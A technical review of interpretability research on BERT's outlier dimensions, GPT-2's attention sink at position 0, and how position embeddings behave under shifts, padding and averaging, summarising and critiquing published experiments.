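A fairer comparison would use a model that receives information about token order but never adds a position vector to the residual stream. Ke and colleagues' separate position scores would make this possible, as would Wennberg and Henter's learned function of distance. If such a model learned well and had no outliers, position embeddings would be a much more convincing cause of the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa. Luo and colleagues leave open how separating position from the word vectors would affect the hidden vectors.

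### Removing outliers after the run

Luo and colleagues then removed the outliers by "clipping", their term for setting the outlying coordinates of a hidden vector to zero. They clipped vectors they had already extracted from the model, so the edit couldn't affect any later layer.

Clipping greatly reduced anisotropy, the tendency of hidden vectors to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. Before clipping, this average was above 0.5 in every RoBERTa layer past the first. After clipping, it was near zero in both BERT and RoBERTa.

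A made-up example shows how one coordinate can have such a large effect. Take two vectors with 767 unrelated coordinates that each have an average square of 1, so that the products roughly cancel. Without any outlier, the cosine similarity is about zero. Now give both vectors a further coordinate with the value 30. The cosine becomes

900 / (767 + 900) = 0.54

although the two vectors still have nothing else in common.

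The real models come close to this. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine similarity into the contributions of individual dimensions. At the output of layer 10 in BERT, one dimension contributed 88% of an average of 0.51. At the output of RoBERTa's last layer, two dimensions contributed 66% and 26% of an average of 0.75. When they removed the strongest dimension from BERT's layer-10 vectors, the new similarities between tokens explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. A cosine measured in the upper layers of BERT therefore mostly reflects one dimension, unless the researcher first rescales the dimensions or subtracts their averages.

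Clipping also made the vectors slightly better at distinguishing word senses. Luo and colleagues tested this on WiC, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, where the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. They answered "same" whenever the cosine similarity of the two word vectors exceeded a threshold. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa, or about 50 more correct answers out of 5,428 for each model. They chose the best layer and threshold on the same pairs they scored, which is a reason for some caution about such a small gain.

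Scores on sentence similarity improved more. When sentences were compared by the averages of their word vectors, agreement with human ratings rose on all seven datasets for both models. On the STS-B benchmark, BERT's rank correlation rose from 0.586 to 0.631. But the scores of a distilled BERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one, fell on five of the seven datasets.

Luo and colleagues tested clipping on three supervised tasks. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its averaged vectors to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Clipping changed no score by more than 0.5 percentage points.

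### Removing outliers during the run

Kovaleva and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that BERT depends heavily on its outliers. They set the gain and offset of each outlier dimension to zero in the normalisation at the end of every layer, so the next layer receives a vector with those coordinates at zero. In BERT-base, the edit changes 48 of about 110 million parameters.

BERT's loss at filling in masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, which corresponds to perplexity rising from about 10 to 93. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left the loss almost unchanged in both models.

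One of Luo and colleagues' three supervised tasks, SST-2, also appears in the other two studies, so it allows a fairly direct comparison for BERT-base:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: clip extracted vectors, then train a classifier on them | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Kovaleva and colleagues: disable both outliers in every layer of a model already trained on the task | 92.5% | 71.7% |
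| Puccetti and colleagues: repeat that edit, averaging five training runs | 92.8% | 76.0% |
| Kovaleva and colleagues: disable both outliers first, then train the model on the task | 92.5% | 90.8% |

These results are compatible because they test different parts of the system. Clipping an extracted vector shows that a new classifier doesn't need the outlying coordinates, while disabling them inside the model shows that the existing layers do. The last row shows that the layers can largely adapt with further training after the edit. Across all the GLUE tasks, models trained with both outliers disabled scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal.

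The effect also depends on which layers are edited. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the outliers only in layer 0 or only in layer 11, the last layer, BERT's loss hardly changed. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and including more layers did more damage. Clipping a vector from the last layer resembles the edit to layer 11 alone, because neither affects any later layers.

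Even the large effect doesn't show that the outliers contain important information, since setting a coordinate to zero also changes the scale of the others at the next normalisation. In the made-up vector above, removing the outlier lowers the standard deviation from about 1.47 to 1.0, which makes every other coordinate 47% larger after normalisation. The later layers never received vectors scaled like that in training. Replacing the outlier with its average value would be a better test, because it would remove most of the information while roughly preserving the scale. Disabling random dimensions isn't an adequate control, since a coordinate of ordinary size has almost no effect on the scale.

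Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero while the model ran, but only in the last four layers and one layer at a time. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not those that most affected the models' predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. An outlier's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance at any single layer. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that removing the largest gains or offsets did less damage than removing the same dimensions throughout the model.

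### Token frequency as another cause

Puccetti and colleagues propose that outliers come from the uneven frequencies of tokens in the training text. They ran a Wikipedia corpus through BERT-base and compared each token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 with how often the token occurs in BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than for random dimensions, and remained when they left out the special tokens CLS and SEP. Without its outliers, BERT also predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom at masked positions.

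The outliers also affect attention. Many of BERT's heads attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation, whatever the current token is. In an example from layer 10, this pattern disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers. Across 1,500 sequences, tokens with larger values in the outlier dimensions tended to receive more attention from other tokens. If later layers depend on this attention pattern, losing it could explain much of the damage to BERT's performance.

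To test the cause, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text, then measured accuracy on MNLI:

| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| SEP after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| SEP only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| SEP after every sentence, half the occurrences of common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

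The third model supports their explanation, since flattening the token frequencies nearly eliminated the damage. But replacing common words at random also destroys much of a sentence's grammar, and this model was the weakest of the three. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller effect could partly reflect poorer training, a milder form of the problem in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The second model is harder to reconcile with their view that SEP's frequency contributes to outliers. SEP appeared about a tenth as often during its training, yet removing its outlier did the most damage. They suggest that the model relied more heavily on this outlier, the only one whose removal was damaging.

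The two retraining experiments also defined outliers differently. Luo and colleagues looked for a coordinate that holds the highest or lowest value in most hidden vectors. Puccetti and colleagues looked for a dimension that has unusually large parameters across layers and whose removal greatly reduces accuracy. Their third model still had two dimensions that stood out by size, but removing either did little harm. That model could still have had outliers by Luo and colleagues' definition. Flattening the frequencies may therefore make outliers less important to the model without preventing them from forming.

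Position and frequency are difficult to separate in BERT, because its special tokens are both very common and concentrated at particular places. Puccetti and colleagues allow that both could play a role, because one outlier matters most in the middle layers and the other nearer the end. But the layer where an outlier matters doesn't show where it came from. Outliers also correlate with frequency among ordinary tokens, which is stronger evidence that they aren't purely positional. Position embeddings may contribute to BERT's outliers, but neither the retraining nor the proposed route through the layers establishes them as the cause.

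### Explanations from larger models

Work since 2025 mostly concerns larger language models and focuses more on how the network uses outliers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) extends the frequency explanation to recent models, linking outlier dimensions to frequent tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) instead traces outliers to the softmax in attention, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Outliers let the model adjust how strongly attention acts in a given context. When the researchers gave models an explicit scaling factor to do this, the outliers disappeared and training converged better.

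*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) connects outliers with normalisation. A very large coordinate increases the number that normalisation divides by, which shrinks all the other coordinates. The same effect complicates Kovaleva and colleagues' edit. Models with a built-in replacement for this rescaling trained successfully with much smaller hidden values. Neither explanation depends on position embeddings, which most recent language models don't have.

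The results may not carry over to BERT, because it places normalisation differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, often the same tokens that attract heavy attention, as at GPT-2's first position. They found that the extreme values and heavy attention occur together mainly because modern models normalise the input to each block, and that they no longer do so when the normalisation is changed. BERT normalises after each block, and its outliers appear at nearly every token. Training BERT with explicit scaling, while keeping its position embeddings, would test whether its outliers serve the same purpose.

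## GPT-2's first position and the attention it attracts

Position 0 lies well off the helix in GPT-2's position embeddings, and it is an attention sink, receiving more than half of the attention in the model's middle layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that later tokens in GPT-2 small give it 56% of their attention on average, regardless of which token is there. When they replaced position 0's embedding with position 1's, this average fell below 2%.

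They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, divided equally between film reviews, maths problems and programming problems. They measured how much attention the last 20 tokens gave to position 0. They averaged this over all heads in layers 3 to 10, because sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last one. They left out the first 20 tokens, which have few other positions to attend to. If the last 20 tokens spread their attention evenly over every position they can attend to, position 0 would receive 3.4% of it.

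### From position embedding to attention score

The sink begins in layer 0's MLP. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding (EPE) of a position as its position embedding plus what this MLP produces from that embedding alone:

EPEᵢ = pᵢ + MLP₀(pᵢ)

Most coordinates of EPE₀ are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average.

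The definition is a simplification, since the real MLP never receives a position embedding without a token. To check it, they ran the MLP on each token vector with and without its position embedding and took the difference:

Nᵢ = [tᵢ + pᵢ + MLP₀(tᵢ + pᵢ)] − [tᵢ + MLP₀(tᵢ)]

The median cosine similarity between EPEᵢ and Nᵢ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0. Also including layer 0's attention and normalisation lowered the median for position 0 to 0.76. At that similarity, about 42% of the squared length of the real contribution lies in directions orthogonal to EPE₀, so EPE₀ captures most of the signal.

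In later layers, each head's key matrix K reads the three large coordinates, and its query bias b converts them into a higher attention score. The bias term in the score, b·(Kxⱼ), can also be written as

(Kᵀb)·xⱼ

For each head, Kᵀb is a fixed list of 768 weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that these weights are unusually large at coordinates 138, 378 and 447, the same coordinates where EPE₀ is large. They also found that the cosine between b and K·EPEⱼ was strongly positive for position 0 and mostly negative for the others. The position embeddings therefore raise the score for position 0 relative to all other positions, whichever token is attending.

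A modestly higher score is enough to make position 0 an attention sink. If a token can attend to position 0 and to 30 other positions that all have the same score, and position 0's score is 3.7 points higher than theirs before the softmax, position 0 receives about 57% of the attention.

### Edits that remove the sink and edits that miss it

Ran-Milo and colleagues then altered each part of this circuit while the model ran:

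| Edit | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | .563 |
| Give position 0 the embedding of position 1 | .017 |
| Swap the EPEs of positions 0 and 1 in the output of layer 0's MLP | .035 |
| Swap their raw position embeddings in the same place | .557 |
| Set the token vector at position 0 to zero | .561 |
| Set every query bias to zero | .251 |
| Make the key matrices ignore coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | .367 |
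| Make them ignore three random coordinates | .563 |
| Skip every MLP | .283 |
| Remove all position embeddings | .099 |

The first edit changes one vector and leaves every token in place. Position 1's embedding is also a normal input for the model, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop to .017. The token at position 0 has little effect on the sink. The end-of-text token usually there may explain how the embedding became unusual during training, but the trained model can form the sink without it.

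The two swaps use the same formula with different directions. Let m₀ and m₁ be the outputs of layer 0's MLP at positions 0 and 1, and let û₀ and û₁ be vectors of length 1 along the two EPEs, or along the two raw embeddings. With α = m₀·û₀, the edit is

m₀ ← m₀ − αû₀ + αû₁

m₁ ← m₁ + αû₀ − αû₁

A made-up example in three dimensions shows how the raw swap can fail. Let m₀ be (1, 0, 40), with the huge value in the third coordinate. If the raw embeddings point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), α is 1, and the swap turns m₀ into (0, 1, 40), which still has the huge value. If the EPEs point along (1, 0, 40) and (0, 1, 0), α is about 40, and the swap turns m₀ into roughly (0, 40, 0), which removes the huge value from the third coordinate.

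After layer 0's MLP, the signal that later heads use to find position 0 lies mostly outside the direction of that position's raw embedding, so an edit along that direction misses most of it. This may not be true of the other positions, because the leading positional directions at layer 2 stay close to those in the position matrix. Edits in the helix's directions should therefore still reach much of the positional signal at that layer.

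The EPE swap is probably also a much larger edit than the raw swap, as in the example, so the difference in size could explain part of the contrast. The exchange is also inexact, because the formula measures α at position 0 and uses the same amount at position 1, which may remove more than position 1 had. However, Ran-Milo and colleagues report that transplanting the EPE moves the sink to the new position, and that swapping position 0 with other positions gives similar results. A large but unspecific disturbance would be unlikely to move the sink in this way.

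The remaining rows show that the circuit is incomplete. Without any query bias, position 0 still gets about seven times an even share of the attention, and ignoring the three coordinates removes only about a third of the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other contributors must exist, and the part of the query that varies from token to token is a likely one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used linear regression to predict how much attention a token gives to position 0 from that token's residual stream at layer 6, with an R² of 0.896. This shows only that the amount can be decoded from the token's vector, but a bias that is the same for every token couldn't produce such variation alone.

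Skipping every MLP leaves half of the attention sink, although no EPE can form without layer 0's MLP. The remaining attention is hard to interpret because the edit disables half of the model's blocks. When all position embeddings are removed, the first position still receives about three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The causal mask could account for this, since the token at position 0 is the only one with no other token to attend to.

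Ran-Milo and colleagues tested only the smallest GPT-2, and they point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without MLPs or without positional encoding. The circuit is therefore only one way to produce a sink.

### How the signal grows

The huge values at position 0 are massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for values whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, whereas BERT's outlier dimensions are extreme for nearly every token. Massive activations and outlier dimensions can also occupy separate coordinates. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in one Llama 2 model and 25 in another, and none of them held a massive activation.

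*The curious case of the bos token* (Dial, 2025) tracks coordinate 447 through GPT-2 small. Its value reaches about 3,000 at position 0 and is typically a hundred times smaller at later positions. Most of the growth comes from layer 2's MLP, not layer 0's. Ran-Milo and colleagues also noticed that later MLPs process position in a similar way, but described their effect as weaker than layer 0's.

Both observations could be right if layer 0's MLP creates the pattern and layer 2's MLP amplifies it. Swapping the EPEs after layer 0 would then still move the sink, because layer 2 would amplify the pattern at its new position. Testing this would require making the same swap before and after layer 2's MLP.

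Layer normalisation limits how much of this growth reaches the attention heads. If one coordinate has a value v much larger than all the others, the standard deviation of the vector is about v/√768. Dividing v by it gives

√768 ≈ 27.7

regardless of how large v is. A value of 3,000 therefore shrinks by a factor of about 108, which agrees with the factor of roughly 100 that Dial observed. Everything else at position 0 shrinks by the same factor, including whatever the token contributed. This would explain why erasing the token has so little effect on the sink.

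Dial also found that, in the middle layers, the keys and values at position 0 are much shorter than those at other positions. Values are the vectors that a head retrieves from the positions it attends to, so a head that attends mostly to position 0 adds little to the residual stream. That could be useful when the head has nothing relevant to retrieve. Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about whether the sink helps GPT-2.

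Dial raised coordinate 447 slightly at position 0, just after normalisation, to check that it affects attention. Attention to position 0 increased for 99.9% of the pairings of a head with a later position in layers 4 to 11. Lowering the coordinate had the opposite effect. The test used a single short prompt, so the consistency across heads is more informative than the exact percentage.

A sink can also form without huge values in the residual stream. Dial trained a GPT-2-style model in which a learned vector replaced the stream at position 0 after every MLP. The values at position 0 stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still attended substantially to that position. Normalisation makes this possible because a coordinate of 3 can dominate a vector whose other coordinates are close to zero. The ordinary models that Dial trained from scratch became unstable after about 8 billion tokens,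 so the experiment doesn't show whether the replacement improves training.

### Effects on the model's predictions

Ran-Milo and colleagues did not measure how much GPT-2's predictions depend on the sink. Other models can depend heavily on massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set the activations to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model depends on these activations, but they act as constants that carry no information about the particular text.

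Delisle and Tan ran a related test on GPT-2. Their main subject is sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features, and they wanted to know how massive activations distort that description. They ran PCA on the residual stream after layer 6, using Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 128 tokens. The first principal component explained about 97% of the variance. They then replaced each token's value along this component with an average and measured the loss in nats:

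| Edit after layer 6 | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.929 |
| First component set to its overall mean | 4.728 |
| First component set to the mean for each position | 3.933 |
| Second component removed | 4.219 |
| Random direction removed | 3.938 |

Replacing this component with a single mean for every token multiplies perplexity by 2.2, but replacing it with a separate mean for each position raises perplexity by only 0.4%. Nearly all the useful variation along the component therefore depends on position and not on the text.

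This is weak evidence that GPT-2 needs a detailed record of position in its middle layers, because Delisle and Tan's appendix shows that the component mostly separates position 0 from the other positions. When they left out position 0 and ran PCA again, the leading component's share of the variance fell from 96.66% to 3.89%. The mean for each position therefore mainly restores the difference between position 0 and the rest. The component also predicts the logarithm of a token's position poorly, with an R² of 0.17, compared with 0.83 for the rest of the residual stream.

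Llama 3.1 8B gives a similar result, although it has no position embeddings. Its loss rises from 2.600 to 4.610 with the overall mean and returns to 2.600 with the mean for each position. The contrast between the two edits can therefore arise without a helix. The second component in GPT-2 is a better candidate for the positional curve, since Song and Zhong found that position was the strongest signal in these layers after they excluded position 0. But the loss alone is not enough to determine what that component represents.

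The overall-mean edit doesn't isolate the effect of position 0 either, because it moves every other token too. Delisle and Tan's figures imply that position 0 lies about 3,000 units further along the first component than ordinary tokens do, in line with Dial's measurement. Tokens with such large vectors make up 1.4% of the data, so the overall mean is about

0.014 × 3,000 = 42

units away from the ordinary tokens. The edit shifts each of them by that amount. By comparison, the typical size of all the variation outside this component is about 64 units. Some of the rise in loss could come from this shift, and some from the loss of the sink.

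The predictions made at position 0 can account for little of the rise in loss. They are such a small fraction of the total that their loss would have to increase by about 57 nats to explain all of it, whereas guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The edit must therefore harm predictions at later positions. This could be because the attention heads at those positions lost the sink, or because the shift damaged those positions' own vectors.

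An edit earlier in the model had a very different result. Delisle and Tan removed the part of the MLP output that lies along the same component, one MLP at a time. The loss fell slightly, from 3.929 to 3.926 when they edited layer 0 and to 3.913 when they edited layer 2. If layer 2's MLP supplies most of the massive activation, one might expect this edit to do more harm.

Normalisation may explain this. If the other layers still supply 500 of the 3,000 units and the rest of the vector has a length of 64, the large coordinate is 27.5 after normalisation, compared with 27.7 before the edit. The heads would receive almost the same key, and the sink would survive. Measuring attention to position 0 after the same edit would show whether it does.

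## Shifting every token along the position embeddings

Shifting every token by the same k positions replaces each position embedding p(t) with p(t + k) but preserves the distances between tokens, so a model that uses only relative position should produce the same output. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) defines this property as invariance to translation. If only one token shifts, its distance from every other token changes, and attention heads should treat it as if it were k places from its actual position.

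### What an ideal helix predicts

This example again uses the made-up helix, with radius 1, 100 positions per turn and an advance of 0.002 per position. An attention head attends one position back and multiplies its scores by 2,000. At position 10, the previous token scores about 3.9 points higher than its neighbours and receives 96% of the attention.

If every token is shifted by 500 positions, the token at position 10 has the embedding p(510). The head then attends most strongly to p(509), which now belongs to the token at position 9. The same rotation links neighbours everywhere on the helix, so the previous token's score still leads by 3.9 points. The head's query bias favours later positions by 0.04 points each, so the shift adds 20 points to every key's score. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

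If only the token at position 20 is shifted, by giving it the embedding p(17), its query in this head best matches p(16). It therefore gives about 94% of its attention to position 16 instead of position 19. The query of the token at position 21 still best matches p(20), but no token has that embedding any more. The closest remaining embeddings are p(19) and the token's own p(21), so it divides its attention almost evenly between position 19 and itself.

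Even with a perfect helix, these results depend on the head's matrices. Suppose the head's score also included the product of the two tokens' coordinates along the axis, scaled by the same factor of 2,000. This would favour the current token over the previous one by 0.008i points at position i, which is 0.08 points at position 10 but 4.08 at position 510. After the shift, the head would no longer prefer the previous token. A uniform shift therefore tests the embeddings and the heads together.

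### Starting sentences at later positions

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, ran the first broad test of uniform shifts. They tested 11 published models with learned position embeddings from the RoBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and BART families. They started each sentence at a later position and left the earlier positions empty, so that no preceding text could influence the result.

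All the models did badly in the first experiments, which shifted every token. Keeping a special first token at position 0 improved the results considerably for all of them, and placing an end-of-sentence token just before the sentence improved them further. The later experiments used both changes, so a shift of k = 100 puts the input at positions 0, 101, 102 and so on. The shift is therefore not quite uniform, because the distance from the first token to every other token grows by k.

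| Test | Models | Effect of a later start |
|---|---|---|
| Give the grammatical sentence of a pair the lower perplexity (BLiMP, 67,000 pairs) | All four families, under 1 billion parameters | Large drops in every family except RoBERTa, worst in GPT-2 and OPT |
| Find the shift at which each BLiMP sentence has its lowest perplexity | The same | No shift is best for over 70% of sentences in GPT-2, while RoBERTa and BART often do best at other shifts |
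| Six reasoning and classification tasks, with no examples in the prompt | OPT, 125 million to 30 billion parameters | Sharp declines on five tasks |
| The same tasks with five examples | The same | Declines of 2% to 40%, generally milder than without examples |
| Fine-tune at one shift and test at another, on three GLUE tasks | All four families, under 1 billion parameters | Lower scores on all three tasks |

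The paper plots most of its scores as curves and gives few exact numbers for how much they drop. The 70% figure for GPT-2 shows a strong preference for the normal starting position, but it doesn't measure how much worse the other positions are, because a sentence counts towards it even if its perplexity rises only slightly elsewhere.

The declines on the six tasks were also irregular. Accuracy sometimes recovered at larger shifts, and when OPT 30B was given no examples, it did best on MRPC, a paraphrase task, at a shift of 300. MRPC was the only task on which performance was generally stable. Shifts tended to reduce performance more in larger OPT models. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models need more data to learn relative position.

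However, OPT's results provide little evidence about the helix. Luo and Love found GPT-2's regular oscillation in only one of the OPT models they measured, the one with 350 million parameters. That model handled shifts on BLiMP better than the GPT-2 of similar size, so a similar pattern in the embeddings does not guarantee similar robustness.

In the fine-tuning test, Sinha and colleagues trained and tested each model at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300. Scores fell when the two shifts differed, which could be because the models had adapted to the positions used in fine-tuning. But scores were also lower when training and testing used the same non-zero shift than when neither used a shift, so the pretrained models must already have worked better at early starting positions. Scores fell most on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability.

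Shifting the positions also changed attention. Sinha and colleagues measured how far away each head's attended tokens were, relative to sentence length, over 5,000 BLiMP sentences. The pattern of distances changed drastically in every layer of GPT-2 but much less in RoBERTa. It shouldn't change in a head that uses only the distance between tokens. But attention to the first token counts as long-range, so some of the change could come from a weaker attention sink at that token.

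### Competing causes of the drop

If the curve were not perfectly symmetric, the attention heads' scores would depend on where the sentence starts. GPT-2's early position embeddings scatter away from the helix, so moving the start of a short sentence from position 0 to 100 takes it from an irregular stretch to a smoother one. If this irregularity were the cause of the harm, moving the start from 300 to 400 would do less harm.

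The period of the helix allows a more specific test. On the made-up helix, a shift of 50 moves each embedding to the opposite side of the circle, and a shift of 100 brings it nearly back to its start. If heads respond to the absolute angle around the circle, performance should fall at half a turn and mostly recover at a full turn. Sinha and colleagues tested BLiMP at every tenth shift, which should be fine enough to show this pattern in GPT-2, but they did not compare their curves with the period of GPT-2's embeddings.

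Late positions might also have received too little training. Measuring the model's loss at those positions in ordinary long texts would test this, because a model that predicts well at position 500 with a full context must have a usable embedding there. Undertraining is plausible for BERT, which was trained mostly on 128-token sequences, but less so for models trained on full-length inputs that each pack in many sentences, because those sentences start at many different positions.

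The effect of losing position 0 is easier to isolate. Ran-Milo and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-2's attention sink by giving the first token position 1's embedding, and shifting every token by k = 1 makes the same change. The right control is to keep the first token at position 0 and shift the rest. Every model in Sinha and colleagues' experiment did better with this control, so the missing first position probably caused part of the original damage. It can't easily explain the drops that remained.

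Shifting also makes the position embeddings conflict with the causal mask. During GPT-2's training, a token at position 500 always had 500 tokens before it. After the shift it may have only five, and attention under the mask can reveal the difference. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch is why GPT-2 and OPT did worst. RoBERTa has no causal mask, which would explain why it did best. But Wennberg and Henter found that the inner products of RoBERTa's position embeddings also depend mostly on distance, so its robustness could come from that or from the lack of a mask.

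Filling the empty positions with neutral text would remove the conflict between the embeddings and the mask. Because the filler might influence the predictions, a fair test would average over many unrelated fillers. It would also put the same fillers before the unshifted sentence, with position embeddings that the target sentence doesn't use in either condition. Without such a control, a drop in GPT-2's performance doesn't show that its curve is asymmetric.

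### Later measurements of shift invariance

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted every token in GPT-2's input by up to 10 positions. For the three sentences they tested, the most likely next token stayed the same under moderate shifts, although GPT-2 was less robust than models with rotary encoding. The shifts left no token at position 0, so the most likely next token can apparently stay the same without one, at least in a short prompt.

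One of these sentences, "The capital of France is", also appears in a code example by Sinha and colleagues. GPT-2 medium normally predicts "Paris", but it predicts "the" after a shift of about 10 positions. The shifted version also has two added special tokens, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. Neither result shows how often GPT-2's predictions would change over a large set of texts.

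A more direct measurement comes from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They computed the position-position part of the attention score, pᵢ·(Mpⱼ), for every head in GPT-2 small. If a head uses only distance, this score is the same for all pairs of positions the same distance apart. They therefore measured how much the scores varied within each distance:

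V = average of (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ₋ⱼ)² over all j ≤ i

where sᵢⱼ is the score and s̄ᵢ₋ⱼ is the average score at that distance. Some heads gave nearly the same score to every pair, and others favoured short distances. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is approximately invariant to shifts in this respect.

That is evidence for the prediction, but it covers only part of the computation. A head that ignores position has V = 0. The calculation also uses the raw position embeddings at every layer, although earlier layers change the positional signal before it reaches later heads. It omits the query bias that helps create the attention sink. GPT-2's output could still change under a shift even if its heads passed this test.

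Unequal scores can also produce nearly equal attention. In a small transformer trained to copy strings, Huang and colleagues found a head with V = 8.39, by far the highest in the five small models they examined. When they applied the softmax to windows of 50 positions starting at 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160, the head gave about 80% of its attention to the previous token in every window.

Huang and colleagues also construct a transformer whose heads exchange roles partway through the input. One head attends one position back over the first three quarters of the positions and two back after that. The other attends two positions back over the first quarter and one back after that. The model performs its task correctly on any input up to half the maximum length, wherever the input starts, but fails at full length. Unchanged output under a shift therefore doesn't prove that each head does the same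 thing at every position.

### Shifts caused by padding

Shifts can also happen by accident when software processes several texts together. The software adds padding tokens to make the texts equally long, and padding on the left moves the real tokens to later positions. A ten-token text occupies positions 22 to 31 when padded to 32 tokens, but positions 118 to 127 when padded to 128. The attention mask hides the padding, so the two inputs effectively differ only in the text's position embeddings.

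Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how often a change of width altered the output of text classifiers:

| Model | Padding | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | Left | 20.1% of 176,778 comparisons |
| Pretrained GPT-2, fine-tuned | Left | 40.0% of 29,463 |
| Qwen3, with rotary encoding | Left | None of 29,463 |
| BERT design, trained from scratch | Right | None of 176,778 |

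Padding on the right leaves BERT's real tokens at their original positions, so its result is not evidence that it tolerates shifts. Qwen3's result shows that left padding alone doesn't cause the changes. Repeating a run gave exactly the same numbers, which rules out random variation.

Kasa and colleagues then numbered the real tokens from 0 regardless of padding, and the changes disappeared. When they restored the shifted positions, the changes returned. This shows that position caused the different labels, but doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape. If a classifier is trained at one fixed width, short texts always sit at the end of the input. A narrower width moves them to positions where short texts rarely appeared in training. The models trained from scratch also had no pretrained helix.

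In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, changing the numbering only after training reduced the labels that changed under a shift to one in 29,463, but five of the 15 models now gave every text the same label. A shift experiment should therefore check that the model still performs its task, as well as whether its labels stay the same.

### Training with shifted positions

The simplest remedy is to train on shifted positions. *SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) adds a random offset between 0 and some maximum K to every position in a training sequence, drawing a new offset each time. The model can't rely on a sentence starting at a particular position, so it has to use the distances between tokens. The offset is zero at test time. Sinha and colleagues report that the method improved machine translation, though it used fixed sine and cosine vectors rather than learned embeddings.

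The small transformers that Huang and colleagues trained with random offsets did have learned embeddings. Most of their heads had a very low V, but there was no matching set trained without offsets, so the benefit of the offsets is uncertain. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training favours shift-invariant heads whenever the task is the same at every offset. Language mostly meets this condition, except at the start of a document, which could explain why GPT-2's heads are approximately invariant without special training.

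An easier solution for padding is to number the real tokens from 0 in both training and use. This prevents the shift but doesn't make the model more tolerant of shifts. Kasa and colleagues found that this numbering changed average accuracy by only −0.15 and +0.32 percentage points in the two GPT-2 families.

### Moving one token or one activation

Apparently no published experiment shifts a single token in GPT-2 by increasing amounts and checks whether attention moves by the same number of places. The closest is in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), which swaps the position embeddings of two capital letters and measures how much attention several heads give each letter. The swap moves two tokens in opposite directions, so it can't show how a head responds when only one token moves.

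There also seems to be no test that moves a mid-layer activation along GPT-2's positional curve in small steps. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a suitable method but applies it to concepts rather than token positions. The method moves the last token's residual stream from the average for one concept value to the average for another, in 50 steps along a curved surface. It changes only the 64 leading principal components. The paper compares the results with those of a straight path.

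The two paths would differ greatly on a helix. Between positions 0 and 50 of the made-up example, the straight path crosses the axis, where the circular part is zero and no position has its embedding, while the curved path passes through p(25). For a previous-token head in GPT-2, the experiment would move the query's positional part back by one, two and three positions along the curve measured at that head's layer. If the head uses the helix as predicted, its attention should move back by the same number of tokens each time.

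## Giving neighbouring positions the same embedding

A uniform shift moves a text along the curve and keeps the differences between neighbouring position embeddings. Averaging removes those differences by giving neighbours the same vector, while keeping each position close to its usual place on the curve. In an August 2023 follow-up to *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia split GPT-2 small's position matrix into groups of 5, 10 or 20 consecutive rows and replaced each row with its group's average. The model's output hardly changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100.

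One test prompt contained about a dozen requests to repeat a quoted string, each followed by the correct reply. The last string was "apple orange", and GPT-2 gave more than 99% probability to some form of "apple" as the first word of its reply. When "orange" came first in the string, GPT-2 gave it an equally high probability. GPT-2 still made both predictions after the averaging, even though, with groups of ten, nine out of ten neighbouring pairs share a position embedding.

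The averaging also barely affected GPT-2's main previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Yedidia names L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4). In a plot over 50 tokens of web text, L4H11's attention looks practically the same with and without averaging.

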